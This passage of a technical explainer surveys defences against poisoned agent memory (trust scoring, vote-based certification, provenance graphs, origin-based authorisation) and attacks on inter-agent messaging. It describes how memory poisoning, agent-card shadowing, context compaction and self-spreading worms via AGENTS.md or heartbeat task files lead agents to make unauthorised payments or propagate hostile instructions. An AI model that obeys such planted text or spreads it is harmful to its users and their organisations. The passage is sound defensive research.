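AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the agent retrieves them, dropping any that are irrelevant, contain orders, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. When this screen was combined with the strictest policy, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded against the three larger models and 20% against Llama.

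Torres and colleagues measured how much the defence reduced the agent's performance on a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events. With the A-Mem memory system, the agent's F1 score fell by 0.01 to 0.04 under the stricter settings. F1 measures how closely the agent's answers match reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of correct tool calls changed little, except for a drop with GPT-5.4-mini under the loosest policy. ExpeL, which learns from past attempts, generally lost more performance as the policies became stricter, and Llama blocked many legitimate memories.

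These drawbacks seem acceptable, but one simulated week may not show what happens to an agent that gets most of its knowledge from outsiders. The attackers also didn't know about AM-Sentry, so the low success rates may not hold against attackers who adapt to it.

### Ranking untrusted sources lower

If the harness can't recognise a false memory, it can at least prefer memories from better sources. Aegis does this by adding a trust score to each memory's similarity to the request. Leaving out some smaller terms, the formula is:

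score = (similarity weight × similarity) + (trust weight × trust)

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted text. With the default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, a trusted memory gains an advantage of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. An untrusted memory overcomes this if its similarity is more than 0.105 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175 higher. The false memories used the wording of the questions, which made their similarity 0.32 higher than that of the genuine ones. The default setting therefore made no measurable difference: 31.7% of answers were correct with it and 30.0% without it.

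Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45. An untrusted memory now needed a similarity score 0.544 higher than a trusted memory's to overtake it. Because similarity can't exceed 1, no untrusted memory could overtake a trusted one that scored 0.46 or more. Two further tests changed which text carried the untrusted label.

| Untrusted text in the memory | Correct answers without the penalty | Correct answers with the higher penalty |
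|---|---|---|
| Only the false memories | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The false memories and harmless text that no answer needs | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The genuine answers, with no attack | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0% looks better than it should, because the penalty also removed irrelevant text that would have distracted the model. In the last test, the search returned none of the memories that contained the answers. The agent usually said it didn't know, which is better than giving a wrong answer but makes the memory useless. The invoice agent could easily be in this position, since customers' addresses and the documentation for its libraries both come from outside.

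Karunanidhi concludes that the penalty has no usable setting, because any weight high enough to stop text written to match a question would also exclude genuine text from untrusted sources. This conclusion is based on the formula, since the experiments tried only two settings and one embedding model. Even with the higher penalty, false memories made up 8.8% of the search results in the first test.

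Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved memories may come from untrusted sources, but hasn't built or tested this. The search returned 15 memories per question, and the undefended agent received all three false ones. A limit of three untrusted memories would have let the same three through. A lower limit would leave less room for genuine outside information, and even one false memory might mislead the model.

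### Comparing memories with each other

According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), most work on defences has concentrated on retrieval. One approach is to have a language model remove suspicious memories before the agent sees them. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in this role as a baseline. Such a model has the same trouble catching a plausible false statement as a filter that screens memories when they are saved, unless another retrieved memory contradicts the statement.

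*MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) examines metadata as well as content, because an attacker who plants many entries may leave a pattern there, such as several accounts adding similar entries within a few minutes. A single entry with a false address would leave no such pattern.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, compare the reasoning that different memories lead to. Suppose the invoice agent has five records of past deployments, and one of them says to fetch settings from an unfamiliar server. The defence works as follows:

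1. The harness retrieves the related records.
2. The model works out what to do from each record separately.
3. The harness scores how far each line of reasoning differs from the others and drops the outliers.
4. It saves a description of the failure as a "lesson" in a separate memory, which the agent consults before later actions.

The fourth step is meant to stop a mistake from becoming a precedent. Wei and colleagues report that the defence cut attack success rates by over 95% with little loss of usefulness.

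A-MemGuard needs several memories that lead to comparable reasoning. Torres and colleagues argue that it doesn't apply to memory systems that store facts, such as a customer's address, because facts aren't lines of reasoning. A-MemGuard can also treat forged entries as the consensus. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, describes an attack that floods the memory with consistent forged entries until the genuine ones are the outliers.

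Memories that agree can mislead an agent even when they are all true. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, changed which genuine records an agent kept and the order in which it merged them into its memory. In experiments with six models, either change could cause undesirable behaviour. For instance, if an agent remembered only the deployments where skipping tests had done no harm, its records would be accurate and agree with each other, but it might conclude that tests are unnecessary. The defences that Pan and colleagues tried helped only partly.

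### How voting can guarantee an answer

Suppose the invoice agent searches the handbook to find out who must approve a release. The search returns ten passages, and the model answers from each one separately. Seven answers name the release manager, two name the team lead, and one says that the passage doesn't help. An ordinary program counts the votes, and the release manager wins by five votes.

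If an attacker replaces a passage, the winner may lose a vote and the runner-up may gain one, so the lead shrinks by at most two. Replacing m passages shrinks it by at most 2m. The winning answer therefore survives if

lead > 2m

| Passages replaced | Worst result for the release manager | Does the answer survive? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 6 to 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | No |

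The guarantee holds whatever the hostile passages contain, because each one can affect only its own vote. In an ordinary retrieval system, the model reads all ten passages together, so a single hostile one can influence the whole answer. But the guarantee protects whichever answer was winning before the attack, even if it was wrong.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence of this kind called RobustRAG, which counts votes to answer multiple-choice questions. Its version of the rule leaves out the m passages that the attacker pushes out of the search results and requires a lead of more than m votes among the rest. In the example with two replaced passages, the release manager would still lead by at least 5 to 2 among the other eight, which is more than the two-vote lead that the rule requires it to exceed.

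Open questions are harder because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It then keeps the frequent keywords and prompts the model to answer from those alone. A second method adds up the model's next-word predictions across the passages.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on ten passages from Google Search, one of them controlled by an attacker. RobustRAG guaranteed a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions, whatever the attacker wrote. At most 15% of actual attacks succeeded, compared with 37–100% without the defence. When there was no attack, RobustRAG was mostly about as accurate as an ordinary system, though its long answers were somewhat worse. It took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer. The tests used models that are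 now old, such as Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Newer models would change these percentages, but the voting rule would stay the same.

*PRA-RAG* (2026), a more recent defence, samples several overlapping groups of three passages and combines their embeddings to reduce the influence of poisoned passages. In its standard test, one of the eight search results is poisoned (20%, rounded down to a whole text).

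### When voting fails

If only one handbook page covers releases, the correct answer wins by 1 to 0 because the other nine passages yield no answer. Guaranteeing the result against even one replaced passage requires a lead of more than two, so there is no guarantee here. An attacker who can edit that page controls the answer, while one who can only add pages needs a single page to force a tie and two to win. Company handbooks often have just one page on a subject, because duplicates are hard to keep up to date.

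Voting also fails when the attacker can plant enough text. RobustRAG's guarantees fell to zero when the attacker controlled five of the ten passages, and the PoisonedRAG attack added five texts for each question. In an agent's memory, the agent itself may write the extra poisoned text. The MemoryDojo experiments found that poison often spreads to newer entries, each of which could count as a separate source in a vote.

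Voting can also reject correct information. If a customer really does move its accounts department, the old address may appear in nine earlier invoices and the new one in a single email, so the old address would win. To tell this email from the attacker's, the harness needs the sender's identity, which voting doesn't take into account.

Finally, a model that answers from each page separately can't combine information across pages. One handbook page may say that the release manager approves releases, and another may say who the release manager is. A model that reads either page alone can't tell who approves releases. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, but didn't test this.

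### Where filters and write permissions help

Filters still catch many attacks that contain instructions, as PromptArmor did with GhostWriter's. A screen can also keep passwords out of memory, where a later attack could extract them. The first three stages of Aegis take tens of microseconds, compared with about 200 milliseconds for detectors that use a language model, so they are fast enough for a harness to run on every new memory.

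Write permissions limit who can add or change text. They also make voting more useful, because voting protects an answer against only a limited number of hostile passages and does nothing to keep attackers from adding more. If only certain employees can edit the handbook and a colleague reviews each change, an outsider can't simply add five pages. An attacker who takes over an employee's account could still change whatever that employee can edit without review, so it helps to let each team edit only its own pages.

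Giving each user a separate memory would prevent attacks such as MINJA, in which one user poisons records that the agent retrieves for another user's request. If people or agents need to share a memory, the harness can check who may read and write each part. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes MAPLE-Guard, a system that also checks an entry when it moves from private to shared memory.

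Permissions do less to protect the memory that an agent writes for itself, because the agent is allowed to write there. If it believes the email about the new address, it uses its own valid permission to save the address. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that a retrieval filter can't distinguish a harmless summary from one based on an attacker's text, and proposes recording what each entry came from.

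## Can tracking origins stop poisoned memory from authorising actions?

A harness can record that an address came from an email even if it can't tell whether the address is genuine. The invoice agent could then save the address and mention it when the developer asks, but the harness would stop it from sending an invoice there until the developer confirmed the address or a source the company trusts supplied it. The agent can still use untrusted text as information, but the harness doesn't let that text alone justify a sensitive action.

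An action gate with trust labels already applies this rule within a session. Extending the rule to memory is harder because an agent usually saves its own summary of what it has read instead of the original text.

### How a summary hides its source

Suppose the agent reads the attacker's email and writes in its memory that the customer's accounts department has moved to a new address. The harness signs the note with the agent's private key. The signature proves that the agent wrote the note, but not where the address came from. Ouyang and Hou point out that a signature check can't distinguish this note from a harmless summary. Labels like those in Fides don't help either, because they last for only one run of the agent.

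Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call this problem "memory provenance laundering". In their example, a web page says to resume a certain workflow when setting up monitoring, and the agent's memory later describes this as the user's own workflow. They had small open models write memories from scenarios based on AgentDojo. With one model, Qwen2.5-3B, 99% of the memories presented outside text as the user's history or an established procedure, but only 8% of the attacks led to an unauthorised action in the next task. Counting only successful attacks would have made the memory look much safer than it was.

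Asking the model to name sources in its notes doesn't solve the problem. In a set of 30 attacks on the same model, 87% succeeded with ordinary notes and 97% with notes that named sources. The harness has to record origins outside the text, where the model can't rewrite them, and something has to check that record before the agent acts.

### MemLineage step by step

MemLineage, which Ouyang and Hou published in May 2026, handles a memory as follows:

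1. **Signed entry.** The harness records who wrote the entry, a hash of the original source, the entry's trust level and the earlier entries it drew on, called its parents. It signs the whole record with the writer's key.
2. **Append-only log.** The harness adds a hash of the entry's identifier and signature to a log that nobody can edit without leaving evidence. To delete an entry, it adds a marker that names the entry and the reason.
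3. **Graph of influence.** Each link from a parent to a new entry gets a weight between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent shaped the entry.
4. **Propagation.** The new entry takes the worst trust level among its strongly linked parents.
5. **Retrieval.** When a search returns an entry, the harness checks its signature and its place in the log, then puts it in the prompt between markers that state its trust level.
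6. **Action gate.** Before a sensitive tool call, the gate looks up the trust levels of the memories that the call's arguments rely on.

The trust levels run from 0 (trusted) through 1 (derived from trusted entries) and 2 (derived from untrusted entries) to 3 (external). The propagation rule is

level(entry) = highest level among parents whose weight is above τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. The attacker's email is external, so it has level 3. If the agent's note about the address has the email as a parent with weight 0.9, and τ is 0.3, the note also gets level 3. A trusted parent, such as the developer's request, can't lower that.

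If no parent's weight is above the threshold, the note counts as trusted. This default lets the user save a reminder that has no parents, but it also means a missing or underestimated link makes hostile text count as trusted.

Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set the weights. The simplest gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent had just retrieved or received from a tool. The second uses another language model to estimate how much each parent influenced the note. This avoids giving full weight to text that the agent ignored, but the second model also reads the attacker's text, which may mislead it. The third measures the model's internal attention to each parent. It requires access to the model's parameters, and Ouyang and Hou haven't evaluated it yet.

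Instead of refusing a suspect call, the gate can ask the user, remove the untrusted memory and let the agent try again, or replace an argument with one from a trusted source. It has separate rules for each argument. In a bank transfer, for example, a trusted bill may set the recipient, but an item on an outside to-do list may not.

### How a threshold can lose the label

Each time an agent summarises its own summary, a judge may see less of the original text in the result. Ouyang and Hou model this with a scripted judge that gives the Kth link in a chain the weight

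w(K) = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

The email's label reaches the last note only if every link's weight is above the threshold. The last link has the lowest weight, so it determines whether the label reaches the note.

| Links in the chain (K) | Weight of the last link | Label kept at τ = 0.10? | At τ = 0.30? | At τ = 0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.630 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
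| 3 | 0.441 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.309 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.216 | Yes | No | No |

With five links, the label survives at any threshold below 0.216. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 because that was the highest value that worked in their tests, which skipped from 0.10 to 0.30. Under these weights, 0.20 would also work. Their paper says that a test with a single link would suggest a limit of 0.30, but in its results the label survives at 0.50 with one link, and 0.30 is the limit for chains of three links.

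The figures 0.9 and 0.7 are assumptions about a judge, not measurements. An operator who doesn't know how a real judge's scores are distributed could choose a threshold near zero, but even a note barely influenced by outside text would then become untrusted.

### MemLineage's results

The main experiment uses scripted attacks and a scripted agent, so each result shows only whether one fixed sequence of events led to the forbidden action.

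| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | Poison saved under the agent's key | Poison summarised by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack works | Attack works | Attack works |
| Signatures and log only | Blocked | Attack works | Attack works |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

MemLineage used the simplest weighting here, setting every link to 1, so the threshold had no effect. The experiment confirms that the rules work as intended when the graph is complete.

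Ouyang and Hou also ran small tests with real models. In one session the agent summarised a hostile document, and in the next it retrieved the summary. GPT-5.3-Codex made the forbidden call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence, and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. Neither did so with MemLineage, though with so few trials the true rates could be as high as 16% and 28%. GPT-5.2 never made the call, even without a defence.

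The AgentDojo test paired each of three banking tasks with each of two attacker goals, for six pairs. Ouyang and Hou ran them with an ordinary agent and with one they had deliberately set up to trust instructions in tool results. The table gives counts out of these six pairs.

| Gate | Ordinary agent: attacks | Ordinary agent: tasks completed | Vulnerable agent: attacks | Vulnerable agent: tasks completed |
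|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or signatures only | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Refuse the call | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove untrusted text and retry | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Replace the argument | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The paper's discussion gives 2 rather than 4 for the ordinary agent when the gate refuses calls. With either figure, six pairs are too few to rank the options. Retrying was the least efficient option, because the vulnerable agent kept proposing the same payment and the gate blocked it 31 times.

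This test also provides little evidence about memory. AgentDojo doesn't carry memories from one session to the next, so the researchers tested the gate without the graph. They took the trusted replacement values from the benchmark's correct answers. A company would need an equivalent source, such as invoice records directly from the bank.

Ouyang and Hou found three ways round their own defence that work with the default settings. The agent can write a note without recording the untrusted parent. The attacker can keep the parent's weight below the threshold while trusted parents keep high weights. The label can also fade over a long chain, as in the table of weights. Stricter settings close all three gaps in scripted tests. One of these settings blocks any sensitive action based on a memory without recorded parents, so it also blocks a reminder that the user saved directly.

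Separate rules for each argument seem worthwhile. In 13 scripted cases, the prompt for a legitimate action also contained untrusted text. A gate that labelled the whole prompt untrusted refused all 13 actions. With rules for each argument, the gate allowed nine and still blocked every value from the attacker.

### Authority that depends on origin alone

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) argues that a graph of influence isn't a safe basis for permissions, because an attacker can affect what the graph contains. Besides summaries, Louck describes two ways to make untrusted text look trustworthy. The agent may pass the attacker's address to a genuine company tool, such as an address formatter, and get it back as the tool's output. Or the attacker may plant the same address in several places, so that the copies appear to confirm each other.

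Louck's scheme, TMA-NM, assigns text an origin when it enters memory, based on the channel through which it arrived, such as the user's prompt or an authenticated tool, and never on the text's description of itself. A note derived from untrusted text is also untrusted, as is the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.

An untrusted value can gain authority in only two ways. At least two independent trusted sources can confirm it, such as the company's own records and the customer's bank. These sources must have separate administrators and no shared source of data. Or the user can approve the action, which creates a single-use token tied to the tool, the value and the amount. If someone changes the recipient after the approval, the token no longer works.

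Louck checked these rules in TLA+, a language for describing a system precisely enough that a program can examine all its possible states. The model had three memory slots, up to two sessions and a requirement of two trusted sources. The program examined all 3,270 reachable states and found none in which an untrusted entry authorised an action without the necessary approval. When Louck removed the origin labels, the program found a violation. A further check showed that every step preserves the security property, but the argument extending this to any number of memories and sessions is partly by hand.

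The proof assumes that the labels are correct. It doesn't show that a harness can always identify which memory a value came from, and Louck admits that a model could assemble a harmful value from several fragments in its prompt without the harness detecting it.

In tests with eight models, 84% of direct attacks and 68% of disguised ones succeeded without a defence. With TMA-NM, none succeeded in 192 attempts of each kind. In the largest test, none of 4,032 attempts succeeded with TMA-NM, compared with 31% without a defence. Louck also rebuilt four attacks published by other researchers. They succeeded 38% of the time against an undefended agent and never against one using TMA-NM.

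A defence modelled on MemLineage stopped the direct attacks in these tests but let through 47% of the disguised ones. This comparison is a bit unfair to MemLineage because Louck assumes that a summary loses its link to the source, whereas MemLineage's simplest weighting links a new note to everything the agent has just retrieved. TMA-NM also needs a record of what a note was based on, since otherwise the note couldn't inherit the right label. So the two schemes are closer than Louck suggests, at least for summaries. They differ more clearly in how they handle tool outputs. Even after Louck changed the MemLineage-style defence to refuse anything with an uncertain source, 74% of attacks that passed through a trusted tool still worked.

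TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources supported. When a legitimate action relied on an untrusted source alone, it always asked the user rather than allowing the action automatically. Louck doesn't know how often two independent sources exist in practice. A small company may well have no second record of a customer's new address, so the invoice agent would have to ask the developer.

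Requiring two sources also limits the harm from a compromised one. In a test with three models, no attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled one trusted source, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent ones. Requiring three sources reduced the success rate to zero.

### The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall

Xu and colleagues' defence, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), requires more trusted memories for riskier actions. Its trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user confirmed and system. An external memory is enough to support reading something. Navigating to a page requires user history, and any purchase, credential change or other outside effect requires the user's confirmation.

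The main rule is that a summary can't increase the authority of its source:

authority(claim) ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it

PPMF applies this rule separately to each claim in a memory. If a note contains an invoice total that the developer has confirmed and an address from an email, the confirmation gives the address no extra authority. Before a tool call, PPMF matches each argument to the memories that support it, using their identifiers where possible and otherwise comparing details such as the address or account number. If several memories match, PPMF goes by the least trusted one.

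Only a recorded event in the user interface can create a confirmation, not the text of a memory, so an attacker gains nothing by writing "the user has approved this" in an email.

In one test with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, 28 of 30 attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with PPMF, which also allowed all 12 legitimate actions. Xu and colleagues built a larger test from 3,680 web pages, in which a filter for suspicious text let through 61% of attacks and PPMF let through none. But every hostile page came with an unconfirmed action and every harmless page with a confirmed one. PPMF could get a perfect score just by checking for the confirmation, so the test's size adds little evidence.

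The results with damaged records are more informative. When a fifth of the records lacked their origin, PPMF still blocked every attack, but only 81% of legitimate actions went through. About 9% of attacks succeeded when Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, and about 11% succeeded when they gave 10% of actions too low a risk label. A confirmed action can also fail if the search doesn't return the confirmation. With 20 irrelevant memories added, 79% of legitimate actions succeeded when the search returned ten results and 99% when it returned 20.

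| | MemLineage | TMA-NM | PPMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to be correct | The record of which entries shaped each note | The origin labels and the independence of trusted sources | The origins, confirmations and risk labels |
| What it then guarantees | An untrusted label passes along every link above the threshold | Untrusted text can't authorise an action without two trusted sources or the user | A claim never has more authority than its least trusted source |
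| Attacks in its own tests | None with a complete graph; three workarounds with default settings | None unless two trusted sources were compromised | None unless confirmations or risk labels were wrong |
| Useful actions lost | 4 of 13 with untrusted text in the prompt | None with two trusted sources; others wait for the user | None with complete records; 19% with a fifth of the origins missing |

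The schemes can't be ranked from the rows, because each group wrote its own tests. All three rely on people to settle doubtful cases, but neither Louck nor Xu and colleagues measured whether users would check the details before approving.

Like any action gate, these schemes don't prevent false answers. Louck reports that poisoned memories still often biased answers under every defence tested, including TMA-NM.

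### How permissions change when a conversation is compressed

Text can also lose its origin within a single session when the harness compacts a long conversation, replacing the earlier turns with a model's summary. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. The harness inserted the summary as a message from the user every time.

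This matters for a gate such as Progent, which writes its rules from the user's request. Suppose the user asks how much they spent in March, and the description of one transaction contains an instruction to send money to an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user hasn't given permission to pay anyone. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's latest request and writes a new policy that allows the payment.

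In a test of 100 cases with GPT-4o-mini writing the summaries, 31 attacks succeeded after compaction with Progent, compared with 33 without a defence. Progent normally keeps the policy from the start of the session, which would avoid this problem. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request because the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions with the fixed policy, compared with 41 of 60 with new policies. Claude Code and Codex don't use Progent, so these figures don't measure how often attacks succeed against either product.

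Newer models are good at spotting planted instructions. They marked the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. But they rarely mark false information. In another test, the user gave the agent their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from the attacker and listed a different account, but it contained no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, the policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases (290 of 320). With GPT-5.5, it did so in 59%. Neither model wrote a policy that allowed the payment when working from the user's own messages.

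A summary can also lose a restriction. If it omits the account number, the new policy may allow a payment to anyone. Of 410 banking policies, 78 allowed the attacker's transfer even though the summary didn't mention the attacker's account. When Fei and colleagues ran the agent under overly broad policies of this kind, it completed the attacker's action in 26 of 80 cases, each time after reading the poisoned item again.

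A better summary can't fully solve this. Fei and colleagues prove that for any gate that sees only text, without a record of who wrote it,

P(allow genuine value) − P(allow forged value) ≤ d

Here d measures how well anyone could tell the genuine and forged texts apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If the attacker's notice looks exactly like one from the landlord, d is 0, and the gate must allow both equally often.

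The proposed defence gives the agent and the gate, Progent, different inputs. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives. At compaction, it copies these messages word for word and signs the complete list in order. The agent reads the summary as usual, while Progent receives only the user's messages. If a message is missing, altered or out of place, Progent gets nothing and allows no tool calls. An attacker could therefore stop the agent from working, but could not grant it permissions. The check for missing messages matters because a later message may cancel an earlier request.

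Fei and colleagues compared several arrangements on 40 attacked sessions.

| Basis for the policy | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest user message only | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| All verified user messages | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| All verified user messages | Those messages only | 1 | 26 |
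| Original request, no compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

Moving the summary into a tool result worked almost as well as verifying the user's messages. But in the rent test, moving the summary left the recipient open in every session, because the latest message didn't include the landlord's account. The one attack that succeeded with verified messages had also succeeded without compaction.

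OpenAI made a related change to Codex on 15 October 2026, so its automatic reviewer of risky actions now treats a summary as the agent's text. In one test, Fei and colleagues edited a saved summary to claim that the user wanted to pay the attacker. The reviewer approved 5 of 33 payments before the change and none after it. Fei and colleagues also built a filter on the same principle. It worked as well as the tags while the conversation stayed inside one program, but it accepted old user messages that an attacker had copied into a session file. The tags are mainly useful when the agent can write to files that the harness later reads back.

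Verifying the user's messages doesn't help when the user tells the agent to take a detail from a document. If the user says to pay whatever account is listed in a notice, the harness can protect the payment only by verifying who sent the notice.

### Deleting a poisoned entry and everything based on it

Suppose the developer finds out that the email about the customer's new address was false. Deleting the note may leave the false address in later notes, since poison spread this way in the MemoryDojo experiments. Records of parents make it possible to find those notes too. With records like MemLineage's, an operator could proceed as follows:

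1. Use the hash of the email to find every entry that came directly from it.
2. Find all entries that list one of these as a parent, then all entries that list one of those, and continue until no new ones appear.
3. Withdraw all of them from retrieval before the agent starts another task.
4. Rebuild any useful notes from sources that aren't affected.

| Entry | Parents | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
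| A: the customer has a new address | The false email | Withdrawn |
| B: last month's invoice went to the new address | A and the invoice | Withdrawn, then rewritten as a record of the mistake |
| C: steps for sending the monthly invoice | B and the developer's instructions | Withdrawn, then rebuilt from the instructions |
| D: the billing service stores amounts in cents | The billing code | Kept |

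MemLineage keeps the log intact when someone deletes an entry, so an investigator can still prove that the entry existed and see why it was deleted. Ouyang and Hou don't test this kind of rollback, and it would probably be harder in practice than in this example.

The search should follow weak links as well as strong ones, because a link below the threshold for propagating labels may still have carried the false address. MemLineage stores the weights of all recorded parents, so the operator can ignore the threshold during a clean-up. If the harness never recorded a link, the search will miss everything beyond it.

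Following every link can also remove too much. If an agent loads its whole memory at the start of each session, MemLineage's simplest weighting would count every note the agent wrote after reading the email as derived from that email. This would include the harmless note about cents if the agent wrote it later. The operator might then do better to restore a copy of the memory from before the email and add back the later notes that someone has checked.

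A rollback affects only the entries in the graph. It can't recall an invoice the agent has already sent, and it won't find the false address in a wiki page the agent edited or in another agent's memory.

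## How can messages between agents be secured?

An agent with a false address in its memory can send it in a message to another agent, which has no record of the email the address came from. The receiving agent also can't ignore instructions in messages, as it might ignore instructions on a web page, because most messages between agents are requests.

Suppose the coding agent asks the deployment agent to put the new billing service on the test server. A conventional deployment program would receive a command with a few fixed fields and do exactly what its code specifies. The deployment agent's harness instead puts the request into a model's prompt, where any sentence may influence what the model does next. If the request mentions that the service gets its settings from a certain address, the model may treat this as background information or as an instruction to fetch the settings.

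The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives every message a role, either "user" or "agent". In its examples, requests have the role "user", which means the requesting side, not necessarily a human. A harness that copied this role into its prompt would give another agent's text the authority of a human user.

### Attacks through messages

| Attack | What it could do to the deployment request |
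|---|---|
| Forged sender | An attacker's program sends a request under the coding agent's name |
| Alteration | Someone between the two agents changes which version to deploy |
| Replay | An attacker resends last month's genuine request, which reinstalls a version with a known flaw |
| False description | A fake deployment agent advertises itself, and the coding agent sends it the company's code |
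| Weak agent steering a privileged one | The coding agent can't access the test server, but its text influences what the deployment agent does there |
| Self-copying text | The request contains text that the deployment agent repeats in its own messages |

Agents find each other through agent cards, which are public files that list an agent's name, skills, web address and login requirements. These descriptions can be false. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In "shadowing", a fake card copies a trusted one and changes only the web address. In "context poisoning", the card's descriptions or example prompts contain instructions, which reach the model of any agent that reads the card. A card can also overstate an agent's skills, because A2A describes a skill only by a name, tags and examples, and has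 no standard registry that could check whether the agent has it.

Yang and colleagues compare the weak agent's attack to a "confused deputy", an old term in computer security for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Splitting a task between agents makes this mistake easier. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) point out that one agent may build a tool's arguments from untrusted data and another may run the tool. The second agent often hasn't seen that data, so it assumes the arguments are valid. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to generate about 1,700 possible threats and had an expert review them, so their catalogue doesn't show how common such attacks are.

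### Text that copies itself

In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated an email worm called Morris II. An assistant saved the attacker's email in its retrieval store, later retrieved it while writing a reply, and copied the hostile text into the reply. The recipient's assistant then did the same.

Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) applied the idea to a group of cooperating agents. One agent reads a hostile document and adds the attacker's instructions to its output, which the next agent takes as input. The instructions can give each agent a different job, such as collecting data or sending it out. The attack worked even when the agents did not share all their messages. Both demonstrations used models that are now old.

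Hostile text can also take over a group of agents without copying itself. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested attacks on systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, assigns work to the others and decides which acts next. Hostile web pages made systems using GPT-4o run the attacker's code in 58–90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. The attacks worked even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection or refused harmful actions, so testing each agent separately would not show that the whole system is safe.

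Researchers have demonstrated worms that survive in an agent's files. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a message that persuades an agent to edit its AGENTS.md file, which the harness loads at the start of every session. The new text includes a rule to pass the attack on to other agents. An infected agent can converse with its next victim and guide it through the same edit. In some versions, the attack travels as a link to a web page or as a skill, so each agent receives an almost perfect copy of it.

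Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, built a worm that spreads through ordinary messages. Because agents often shorten or rephrase messages, the researchers had one model write candidate texts, a second imitate how agents summarise them, and a third judge whether the instructions survived. They also wrote a program that searches an agent framework's source code for files that the agent can write and the harness later puts into a prompt. It found 31 such files in three open-source frameworks, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes.

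Many of these agents have a "heartbeat". At regular intervals, the harness loads a file of pending tasks and asks the model whether anything needs doing. The worm uses this as follows:

1. The attacker posts a message in a channel that the agent reads.
2. The agent writes the instructions, or a version of them, into its task file.
3. At the next heartbeat, the harness puts the file into the model's prompt.
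4. The agent follows the instructions and posts them in a shared channel.
5. Another agent reads the post and repeats the process.

After the first message, the worm spread without human help, making three hops within each framework and three in a chain that crossed between frameworks. With a heartbeat every ten minutes, three hops would take about half an hour at most. An infected agent that could only use files and messages also got a more privileged agent to carry out the attacker's actions.

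Zha and Wang report that both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the instructions 100% of the time, over one hop and over several. They don't give the number of trials, and newer models might resist better. They also found that the models followed text in the user's part of the prompt more often than text in the system prompt, but they describe the rates only as "high" and "lower". If this result holds more widely, harnesses shouldn't put other agents' messages in the user's part of the prompt.

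### Mutually authenticated connections

TLS is the standard protocol for encrypting web traffic. Normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, both sides do:

1. The deployment agent presents a certificate, which links its name to a public key and has the signature of an authority that the company trusts.
2. It proves that it holds the matching private key by signing data from this particular connection.
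3. The coding agent does the same.
4. The two sides agree on new keys and use them to encrypt and authenticate everything they send.

An outsider can't open a connection as the coding agent without the agent's private key, and someone on the network can't change a message without the recipient detecting it.

A2A Protocol requires encryption in production and requires the receiving agent to authenticate every request. The receiver's card lists the credentials it accepts, so the strength of authentication depends on which ones the receiver's operator has chosen. The specification only recommends that the sender check the receiver's certificate, and a sender that skips this check may send encrypted messages to an impostor.

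A secure connection protects a message only until it reaches the other end. Companies often put a gateway or message queue between agents. The deployment agent then has a secure connection to the queue, but it must trust the queue's record of who wrote each message.

### Signed agent cards

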